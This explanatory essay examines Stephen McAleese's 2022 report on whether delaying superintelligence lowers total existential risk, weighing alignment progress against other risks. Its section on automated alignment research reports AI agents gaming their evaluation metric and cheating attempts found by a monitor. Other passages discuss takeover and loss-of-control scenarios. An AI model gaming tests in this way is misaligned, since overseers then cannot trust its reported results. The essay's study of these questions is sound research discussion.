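# Stephen McAleese on whether shorter AI timelines raise or lower existential risk

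## The 2022 report and the question it asks

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, and a shorter timeline means an earlier arrival. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) asked which arrival date for very advanced AI would make such a catastrophe least likely. A later date gives researchers more time to make the technology safe, but it also means humanity faces other dangers for longer without the technology's help.

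McAleese wrote the report as his final project for the Machine Learning Safety Scholars program (MLSS), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2022. He posted it that August on LessWrong, a forum for writing on AI risk and related subjects. According to Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the program lasted ten weeks and took mostly undergraduates, and the optional final project filled the last two weeks. The person who reviewed McAleese's proposal worried that the question might be intractable, especially for a short project. McAleese later explained that he went ahead because the subject confused him and he did not think it had a simple answer. He calls his main estimates very uncertain and aims only for them to be within the right order of magnitude.

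### A question about the best date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be as capable as humans across a wide variety of tasks. McAleese expects further improvement to turn AGI into artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he describes, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words, as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He is concerned with when ASI, rather than AGI, will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue goals that are good for humanity.

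Most people who work on timelines try to predict when such systems will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power a transformative AI would need and extrapolated past progress to estimate the year when developers would have that much. McAleese objects that forecasters tend to treat the arrival date as fixed and inevitable. He asks which date would minimise total existential risk, which is the cumulative probability over time of an existential catastrophe from any source.

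Restricting the question to one aim suits some philosophers' view that effects on the far future outweigh everything else about our choices today. It leaves out people who will die of old age or disease before ASI arrives but might have been saved by its medicine. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want ASI sooner. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* asks a related question, how much AI risk humanity could rationally accept, and fairly easily reaches answers of a few percent. Selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more.

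Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what timing would be best for people who already exist. He had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left that for future work "which might never get done". So he has not yet fully treated McAleese's version of the question, though he supplied most of its concepts.

### State risks and step risks

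The most useful of those concepts is Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are the standard example. If nobody builds a way to deflect them, a large one is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first ASI. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a transition risk.

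Humanity has a reason to end a state risk early, since each further year adds to the total risk. For a step risk, there is no general reason for or against postponing the dangerous transition, and it depends on the case, according to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum. McAleese thinks postponing ASI could be worthwhile because alignment research makes the transition safer over time. He guesses that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, for example from 50% to 49%.

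McAleese expects cumulative risk to jump when the first ASI appears. Unlike with other steps, he expects it to stop rising afterwards, whether or not the ASI is aligned. An unaligned ASI would already have caused the catastrophe, while an aligned one would pose no threat itself and would be powerful enough to remove the remaining threats, for instance by devising defences against asteroids or by settling space so that civilisation could outlive the Earth. An aligned ASI that arrived early would therefore shorten humanity's exposure to other risks.

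That second branch depends more on the definition of ASI than on evidence. An aligned system only somewhat better than humans might be unable to end other dangers quickly, and governments that saw it as a threat to their interests might go to war over it. McAleese has accepted that conflict could become more likely just before or after the first ASI appears. The levelling-off is best read as a simplification that holds for a very powerful system but less well for a modest one.

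McAleese does not give a formula, but with that simplification, total existential risk is 1 − S × (1 − A), where S is the chance that humanity survives all other dangers until ASI arrives and A is the chance that ASI then causes a catastrophe. Waiting lowers A if alignment research succeeds, but it also lowers S.

Under the formula, the size of the AI risk, A, is not enough to decide whether to delay ASI. If A were 50% and no amount of research could reduce it, waiting would gain nothing. The decision depends on how fast each risk changes, and McAleese's working test favors delaying ASI if a year of research removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. If anything, this test leans slightly too far toward haste, because it counts the full risk of a catastrophe during the wait, even in cases where ASI would have caused one anyway. With A near 50%, a year of waiting would have to add almost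 two percentage points of other risk to cancel a one-point reduction in A from research.

Bostrom had already judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. He inferred that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad because it brings machine intelligence sooner. In the same book, he raised the possibility that it would be better for ASI to come before other dangerous technologies, which also bring step risks. McAleese addresses both points and assigns rough numbers to them.

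### Why ASI would be dangerous by default

Delaying ASI is useful only if ASI would be dangerous. McAleese argues that it would be unless its makers take careful countermeasures, and he borrows the core of the argument from *Superintelligence*. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which he takes to mean that intelligence and good goals are not correlated, so making a system more intelligent will not make it benevolent. His argument needs only the weaker claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, because then its makers cannot rely on its intelligence to give it a good one.

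Good goals are also hard to specify. Programming a machine to count the digits of pi is far easier than programming it to bring about human flourishing, and the goals people would welcome are a tiny part of all possible goals. Even a pointless goal can lead to great harm, because acquiring resources helps with nearly any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. An ASI that maximised its chance of reaching a trivial goal would have reason to keep building mines and power plants until nothing could live on Earth.

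Competition is another problem, because a team that wants an aligned ASI must work out how to build it and how to align it, whereas a careless team only has to build it. In a race, the careless team may well finish first. McAleese supports this with the example of nuclear fusion. Physicists built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but nobody has yet generated commercial electricity from controlled fusion. Fission is a counterexample, since the first controlled reactor ran in 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb. The claim that safe versions of a technology take longer looks plausible for AI, but the history of nuclear power gives it little support.

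The point about the tiny share of good goals is also limited, because McAleese introduces it by imagining an ASI with a random goal, and no developer picks goals at random. The argument establishes that a good outcome takes deliberate work, but not how likely that work is to succeed, on which his sources differed widely. Respondents to one expert survey gave an average 18% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the median respondent in another gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI this century at about 10%, a figure that already assumes serious efforts to reduce it.

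### Arrival dates in 2022 and in 2026

In 2022 McAleese could treat existing systems such as GPT-3 as too limited to threaten humanity, and the forecasts he collected suggested that advanced AI was still many years away. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, the median expert gave even odds that by 2040 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He reports that a second survey gave even odds 50 years after 2016, or by 2066. The forecast for AGI on the platform Metaculus was 2041. Cotra had just moved her median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, from 2050 to 2040.

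Only the Müller and Bostrom survey asked about superintelligence directly. Its respondents gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. McAleese added those intervals to 2040 and entered "10% by 2042" and "75% by 2070" in his table. These figures assume that human-level AI arrives by 2040, which the respondents gave only a 50% chance, so the table makes the timing of superintelligence look more certain than the survey supports.

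Forecast timelines have since become much shorter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) cautiously reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few maintain it is already here. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published much shorter timelines on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to McAleese's ASI but somewhat easier to reach, since ASI must be much smarter than the best humans,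 not just better than them.

Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

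The forecast deserves some caution because it changes so much with one uncertain estimate about one company. The group also published in a hurry and acknowledged that its modelling may contain errors. But there is evidence besides the METR figure. Extending Anthropic's own data on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Both methods assume that recent trends continue, and the workers may be too optimistic. Even so, someone who heavily discounted the METR estimate would find it hard to return to a forecast of 2040.

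Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though many sceptics remain. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

These dates change the practical question. In August 2022, an arrival in 2040 would have given alignment researchers about eighteen years, and McAleese could reasonably discuss slowing AI by years or decades. If ASI may arrive in 2028 or 2030, decisions now mostly concern delays of months or a few years. In his 2026 paper, for example, Bostrom finds that under many assumptions existing people would do best if developers moved quickly to AGI and then paused briefly before deploying it in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial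 Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a halt lasting decades, arguing that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

Over a short delay, the slow-building dangers hardly affect the comparison, since one more year barely changes the odds of an asteroid strike. The comparison then depends on how much alignment researchers could achieve in a brief period just before ASI, and on whether some other dangerous technology would arrive in the same period. Hurrying also has much less possible benefit by then, because when ASI is perhaps two years off, bringing it forward can spare humanity at most two years of other risks.

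McAleese concludes that delaying ASI will tend to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

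## The case for a later date: more time for alignment research

The case for waiting depends on how quickly alignment research makes ASI safer. McAleese first estimates how likely an ASI would have been to cause an existential catastrophe if somebody had built it in 2022, when he was writing. If nobody had ever worked on alignment, he thinks the probability could be 90% or higher. He takes Ord's 10% as the lower limit, since by 2022 humanity had made little of the effort that Ord assumes in his estimate. McAleese settles on 50%, the midpoint.

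These limits are loose. The 90% is a judgement about what happens by default, and Ord's 10% allows for the chance that nobody builds ASI this century, so his estimate of the risk if someone does build it must be higher. A starting point of 50% fits the argument, but so would 30% or 70%.

McAleese describes two ways to estimate the rate of improvement. One is to estimate progress over a short period and extrapolate. The other is to estimate how long it will take to solve the whole alignment problem, which he would consider solved once the risk from creating ASI falls to something like 1 in 1,000. He guesses that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, which implies about fifty years of work from a starting risk of 50%. Because he derives the fifty years from that guess, the second method is not an independent check on the first.

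McAleese does not base the one-point figure on any measurement of past progress. If it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, alignment would take five years or five hundred. An error that large would hardly affect a comparison with asteroids, but it would greatly affect a decision about how long to wait.

### A straight line or a curve

McAleese expects the pace of research to depend on three things. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, in which case the risk would fall quickly and then level off. Growth in the field works against this slowdown, since more people can work on parts of a problem at the same time and a larger field tends to have better people at the top. However, each person may get less done. Alignment work should also become more relevant as ASI approaches. Many experiments need an actual model, and researchers who pick the wrong kind years in advance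 may learn little about the eventual ASI. More capable models may also follow instructions better, which would make some of the work easier.

McAleese guesses that the diminishing returns and the two opposing effects roughly cancel, so progress in alignment research is linear. He adds that even if progress is uneven, its average rate will be linear. That is true of any curve between two points, and it doesn't help decide whether to delay AI, because the benefit of a one-year delay depends on how fast research is progressing in that year.

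A reviewer of the project called the straight line the core of the argument and thought McAleese had not justified it. The reviewer would be very surprised if cutting the risk from 2% to 1% took about as long as cutting it from 50% to 49%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The first step halves the remaining risk, while the second removes a fiftieth of it. McAleese replied that he had assumed diminishing returns and expected the other two effects to offset them, but that he may have underestimated the diminishing returns. He kept the straight line in his graph and added an exponentially falling curve.

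On an exponential curve, research removes the same fraction r of the remaining risk each year, so a risk that starts at 50% falls to 50% × (1 − r)^t after t years. Two illustrative curves show that the choice of r matters a lot. One starts at McAleese's pace of one percentage point in the first year, so r is 2%. The other reaches 1 in 1,000 after fifty years, as his straight line roughly does, which requires r to be about 11.7%.

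| ASI arrives in | Straight line | Exponential, same first-year fall | Exponential, same fifty-year finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 42% | 43% | 19% |
| 2040 | 32% | 35% | 5% |
| 2072 | about 0% | 18% | 0.1% |

If the reviewer is right about diminishing returns and McAleese is right about the first year, alignment takes about 300 years instead of fifty. If McAleese is instead right about the fifty years, research removes almost six points in the first year and still removes more than two in 2028. The annual gain drops below one point only after about fifteen years. So the reviewer's objection weakens the case for very long delays but may strengthen the case for short ones. The best delay also depends on how fast other risks build up.

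### Forecasts for different arrival dates

Few people have estimated how existential risk from AI varies with AGI's arrival date. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, pointed out that earlier surveys had asked about AI risk and about timelines, but not about how the risk varies with the timeline. He gave his own estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, given when AGI arrives. The last column of the table divides each fall in risk by the number of years between the midpoints of the two periods.

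| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of arrival then | Risk of catastrophe if so | Fall from previous period, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | – |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 0.7 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 0.3 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | no end date |

Lifland's risk estimate falls slightly faster than McAleese's at first, but soon falls much more slowly. McAleese's line reaches 12% by 2060, whereas Lifland still expects a 45% risk after that date. This flattening looks like diminishing returns, but it may partly result from Lifland's use of round numbers. He lowered his estimate by five points for each successive period, even as the periods got longer, and described the figures as a very rough translation of his intuitions.

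He gave humanity about even odds of a good outcome and divided the good outcomes into three groups. In 10% of all cases, alignment is fairly easy and the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with much help from weaker AI systems. More time probably helps in these cases, partly because the field can grow. In the last 20%, governments and companies also slow down and spend a long time with systems that are useful for research but can't yet cause a catastrophe. He was unsure whether a later date would help here, since the leading developers might by then care less about alignment. He also suspected that longer timelines could mean less time with powerful systems.

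In October 2022, Metaculus opened a question on nearly the same periods. It shows a much steeper fall, from 50% for 2025–2029 to 28% for the 2030s and about 15% later. But these numbers appear under the heading "My Prediction", and nothing identifies them as the community's forecast, so they are weak evidence for a steeper slope.

Even a well-supported forecast of this kind would not measure the effect of delay, because the arrival date is also evidence about other things that affect risk. If AGI arrives in 2028, its developers have probably built it from the kind of language model that alignment researchers already study. If it arrives in 2070, that approach has probably failed to produce AGI, and the systems that replaced it might be harder to align. Late arrivals could then look dangerous even if every extra year of research helped. The forecast could also overstate the benefit of delay,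 because an early arrival might be a sign of a reckless race, and moving the date back would not make the racing companies careful.

A deliberate delay differs from both cases. Governments able to agree on one would probably be better at cooperating on safety in general, and researchers would spend the extra time working with systems close to AGI instead of waiting decades for them to appear. Lifland's 2022 risk forecasts fall slowly as the AGI date gets later, yet in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he argues for many years of slowdown. These views are compatible if he expects a year of deliberate delay to reduce risk more than a year in which AGI merely happens to be late.

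### More researchers, and cleverer ones

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that technical AI safety now has the equivalent of 600 full-time workers, up from about 300 in 2022. The number in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from 100 to 500. The exponential curve he fitted to the data shows the technical workforce growing by about 21% a year.

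He got these numbers by looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then making what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current count might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to adding more organisations and partly to a simpler model, which assumes each organisation has always been its present size. That assumption inflates the early counts, so if anything the field has grown faster than 21% a year.

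This bears on the reviewer's exception for exponential growth. Suppose each unit of research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. To keep risk falling in a straight line, the field would have to do about 34 times as much research to cut it from 2% to 1% as to cut it from 50% to 49%. Those two steps are 48 years apart, so the required growth averages under 8% a year, well below what McAleese measured. But it rises from 2% a year at first to about 70% in the final year. On this model, the straight line is too pessimistic about the near future, as long as the field keeps growing and the later problems are not much harder than the early ones.

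Growth also makes the last years before ASI the most productive. In a field that expands by 21% a year, each new year of work equals about a fifth of everything the field has done before. A year's delay in 2028 would therefore add far more research than a year's delay in 2015 would have. But alignment is a small field compared with capabilities research, which another commenter on the 2025 count estimated was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, alignment researchers are falling behind, and growth in their numbers can't substitute for delay.

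McAleese also considered whether researchers themselves could become more intelligent. Over several decades, genetic engineering might produce people far cleverer than anyone alive today. They would speed up both the creation of ASI and its alignment, but he thought alignment would gain more, and he counted this as another reason to delay. Developers can build powerful AI by trial and error, whereas aligning an ASI may take foresight, planning and mathematical ability. Cleverer people might also be quicker to see why alignment matters. The reviewer objected that enhanced humans could have different values or subjugate everyone else, and McAleese agreed that he had not emphasised the downsides enough. He had already noted that the first enhanced researchers would probably come too late if AI progressed quickly. If ASI arrives around 2030, as forecasts suggest, a child engineered today would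 still be a small child, so the idea matters only to people who propose halting AI for decades.

McAleese suggested a substitute that was available right away, which was to turn alignment problems into concrete challenges and benchmarks so that researchers could make progress on them by trial and error too. AI systems have since begun to do that kind of work.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

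Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as humans might have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. Methods are scored by how much of the gap they close between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, then closed 97% in five more days for about $18,000.

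The result only partly held up. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks it had not seen and 47% on coding tasks, while the second-best made coding performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a full-size commercial model. Some agents also tried to game the test. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer without using its teacher.

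In August, Anthropic reported a broader test on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Claude worked on them one at a time, and for each found a training method that improved the target scores without reducing the model's measured abilities. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six experienced safety researchers. The conditions favoured Claude, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's advantage over the best human proposal was much smaller, at 20%.

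The test most relevant to rapid AI progress had a weaker model work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and a monitor found attempts at cheating in 2.4% of the research transcripts.

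In both studies, the agents were trying to improve a numerical score. In its full account of the August work, Anthropic distinguishes the failures it studied, which have established benchmarks, from problems whose answers people struggle to judge, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. On those harder-to-judge problems, an automated researcher could make mistakes that its human supervisors miss.

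Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, explains why this limit matters for timelines. Alignment experiments take much the same skills to design and run as experiments to make AI more capable, so he expects AI to automate both at about the same time. Conceptual work, which includes deciding what alignment means and how to measure it, is harder to automate because nothing reliably shows whether an answer is an improvement. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, adds that it is also hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. This is probably the most important question about ASI, and a benchmark on today's models cannot settle it.

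### Whether to count in years

McAleese's slope measures progress per calendar year at a time when humans did the research, so it becomes less useful once machines do much of the work. For physical technology, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests counting how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year after AI had automated scientists' intellectual work. The same unit suits alignment. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year did in 2022, and a one-year delay might lower the risk by ten points instead of one. Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once AGI exists.

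If alignment research and capabilities speed up equally, ASI arrives sooner but after the same amount of alignment work, so it is no safer. Holding capabilities back while alignment work continues does improve safety, which makes a well-timed delay more valuable than McAleese's figure implies. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that AI systems that take over the alignment work will still need enough time to do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

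How much a short delay could achieve depends mainly on whether AI systems can do the conceptual work. If that work is half of the research and only humans can do it, automating the other half completely would only double the overall pace, and a delay of a few months would achieve little. If AI systems can do the conceptual work too, and people can check it, a few months might produce as much research as many of the years in McAleese's argument. The published experiments give good evidence that AI systems can automate the measurable work, but almost none that they can automate the conceptual work.

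Lifland expects the slower case and does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with the help AI companies hope to get from their own models. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years is much shorter than the fifty McAleese thought alignment would take, but far longer than the few months a company could arrange on its own.

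## The case for an earlier date: other risks accumulate while we wait

A delay gives alignment researchers more time, but it also leaves humanity longer without an aligned ASI to protect it from other risks. McAleese bases his estimate of this added risk on *The Precipice* (2020), in which Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate per century | McAleese's category |
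|---|---|---|
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Step |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | Step |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | Step |
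| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Step |

The state risks add up to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, about 300 times the yearly state risk. If the state risks were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could delay ASI for a thousand years without accumulating significant risk. At Ord's rates, a thousand years would add about 3%.

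The step risks are much larger. McAleese treats the three that don't involve AI as independent and gets a total of about 8% a century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. More than half of that comes from the two vaguest categories. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA writes that "other" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, and is surprised that Ord rated both categories so high. Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

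### Bringing ASI forward

McAleese considers these step risks the best reason to hurry. Only a few governments have ever had nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing that could take universal surveillance or much better global coordination, and humanity may not manage either without help. If an aligned ASI came first, humanity would face only the AI transition without its help, rather than several other dangerous transitions as well. McAleese calls the strategy of developing ASI first "reordering."

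The order of the transitions matters only because an aligned ASI would make the later ones safer. If it didn't, the chance of surviving all of them would be the same in any order.

McAleese replies that building ASI sooner, so that it comes before other dangerous technologies, leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit or even raise total risk. He would rather slow down those technologies, so that ASI can come first without arriving any sooner. He doesn't fully settle the question of timing, but because AI is probably the largest step risk, he leans towards some delay, though not one of hundreds of years.

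### What a year of waiting costs

Comparing 8% with 10% can't settle the question, because both are totals for a century and the decision depends on how the risks change from year to year. The following calculation is not McAleese's, although it uses his numbers and Ord's. Let T be the length of the delay in years, h the yearly risk from everything except AI, and R(T) the chance that ASI causes a catastrophe if it arrives after that delay. Humanity's chance of survival is then:

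P(T) = exp(−hT) × (1 − R(T))

Waiting a little longer pays if the yearly fall in R, divided by 1 − R, is greater than h.

If Ord's risks fall evenly over the century, h is about 0.09%. With R at 50% and falling by one point a year, launching immediately is best only if h exceeds 2%. McAleese's threshold of 1% is right only at the end of that decline, when ASI has become almost safe. If h is between 1% and 2%, it is best to wait for part of the decline. At an h of 1.5%, for example, the best delay is about 17 years.

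The table shows the best delay at Ord's value of h for McAleese's straight line and for two exponential curves, one that matches the line's rate of change in the first year and one that matches its value at year fifty.

| How AI risk falls | Best delay from 2022 | AI risk at launch | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 years | 50% | 50% |
| Straight line | 50 years | about 0% | 96% |
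| Exponential, same first-year pace | 122 years | 4% | 86% |
| Exponential, same fifty-year finish | 34 years | 0.7% | 96% |

The 122-year delay is unrealistic because it assumes that h stays constant for over a century and that nobody builds ASI in the meantime. But the preference for delay is hard to overturn. Tripling all of Ord's non-AI figures raises h to about 0.28%, yet the straight-line answer stays at fifty years and the 122-year answer falls to about 70.

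A bigger weakness is the assumption that the risks are spread evenly over time. If the whole 8% fell within the next ten years, h would be nearly 0.9% during that decade, still below the threshold. On the straight line, launching immediately would give a 50% chance of survival, waiting ten years 55%, and waiting fifty years 91%.

Launching ASI early is safer if the other danger is sudden and only a short delay is possible. If the whole 8% risk falls in the coming year and governments can postpone ASI by only that year, launching first gives a 50% chance of survival, while waiting gives 47%. To break even, the year of research would have to cut AI risk by about 4.6 points instead of one. If a long delay is possible, launching early is safer only once AI risk has already fallen to around the 8% still posed by other dangers.

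### Dangers that cluster just before ASI

Other risks may well be concentrated in the years before ASI, partly because AI contributes to them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord points out that AI is speeding up biology, which leaves less time to prepare for each new danger. Language models could also help more people learn to make and release a pathogen. Some protective technologies have improved too, with faster vaccine development and sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen.

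Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, adds that war between great powers may be especially likely in the run-up to ASI. If so, humanity has a good reason to spend as few years as possible in that period, but a much weaker reason to enter it sooner. A year's pause in AI development adds less risk if it comes before AI can help amateurs make pathogens than if it comes afterwards.

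AI systems that already exist also create state risk, and a pause doesn't remove it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Pausing for a month adds exposure to the current model, but safety research during that month lowers the hazard from every later model. The pause is worthwhile if it removes more hazard than it adds, a condition Gan credits to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026).

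At the start of the period, standing still has a hazard of about 0.24% a month, or almost 3% a year, which is some thirty times the h from Ord's figures. But a month of safety research at the usual pace removes about fifty times as much later hazard as a month of standing still adds. The balance reverses around month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the transition is left to make safer. So the case for delay can be strong even if h is high, provided the delay starts early and researchers use it well. Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, and if it removed none, a pause would only add risk.

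### Faster progress through a dangerous period

Economists have made a more general argument for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the yearly hazard, δ, depends only on the level of technology, L. Total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time humanity spends there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(L) ÷ (dL/dt) dL

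Faster progress means humanity spends less time at each stage of technology. If one stage carries an existential risk of 0.1% a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 5% to 2.5%. The yearly risk may rise for a while, but only because dangers humanity would have faced anyway arrive sooner.

This helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast technology advances. Stopping progress would leave the hazard constant, which also makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might fall at first, but humanity would then have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

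Growth can also improve policy. Richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as they develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

They apply the argument to AI in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Someone who wants only to minimise total risk should prefer faster AI development if three conditions hold:

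- AI speeds up technology across the board.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises at most roughly in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

They add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI deployment or whether to slow particular sectors of AI development.

McAleese's case for delay depends on an exception to this model, since he expects researchers to make ASI safer as time passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar exception, in which protective measures improve over time however fast technology advances. In their example, accelerating technology turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Alignment research by humans looks a lot like that exception. If AI systems did most of the research, safety would improve along with technology, and Trammell and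 Aschenbrenner's argument would apply better.

### Forecasters who disagree with Ord

Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger in the case for hurrying, but Ord's estimate of the risk, 1 in 30, is contentious. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of such estimates, argues that he gives too little support for it.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts forecast various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared the superforecasters' median forecasts with Ord's estimates.

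| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| All sources | 16.67% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Ord includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers, while the tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people were left. But even if every engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity permanently ruined its prospects, the superforecasters'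 figure would be only 0.8%, a quarter of Ord's.

Lower estimates of other risks weaken the case for hurrying, but the superforecasters also gave much lower estimates for AI. In a follow-up survey, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. If a year of research removed a fiftieth of that risk, as in McAleese's first year, the risk would fall by 0.02 percentage points. Their median forecasts imply a risk of roughly 0.008% a year from everything except AI, so a year's delay would still remove more risk than it added, but by less than three to one instead of about twenty to one. The tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI at 3% by 2100, which would strengthen the case for delay. Hadshar and the institute caution that there is little evidence about anyone's accuracy over such long periods. The engineered-pathogen figures also come from a single survey after the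 tournament, without the debate that preceded the other forecasts.

### Whether an aligned ASI would remove the other risks

All these comparisons assume that an aligned ASI would end the other dangers. The reviewer of McAleese's project found a large reduction plausible but doubted that the risks would fall to zero. McAleese answered that very low risk follows from the definition of an aligned ASI, and he added that reasoning to his report.

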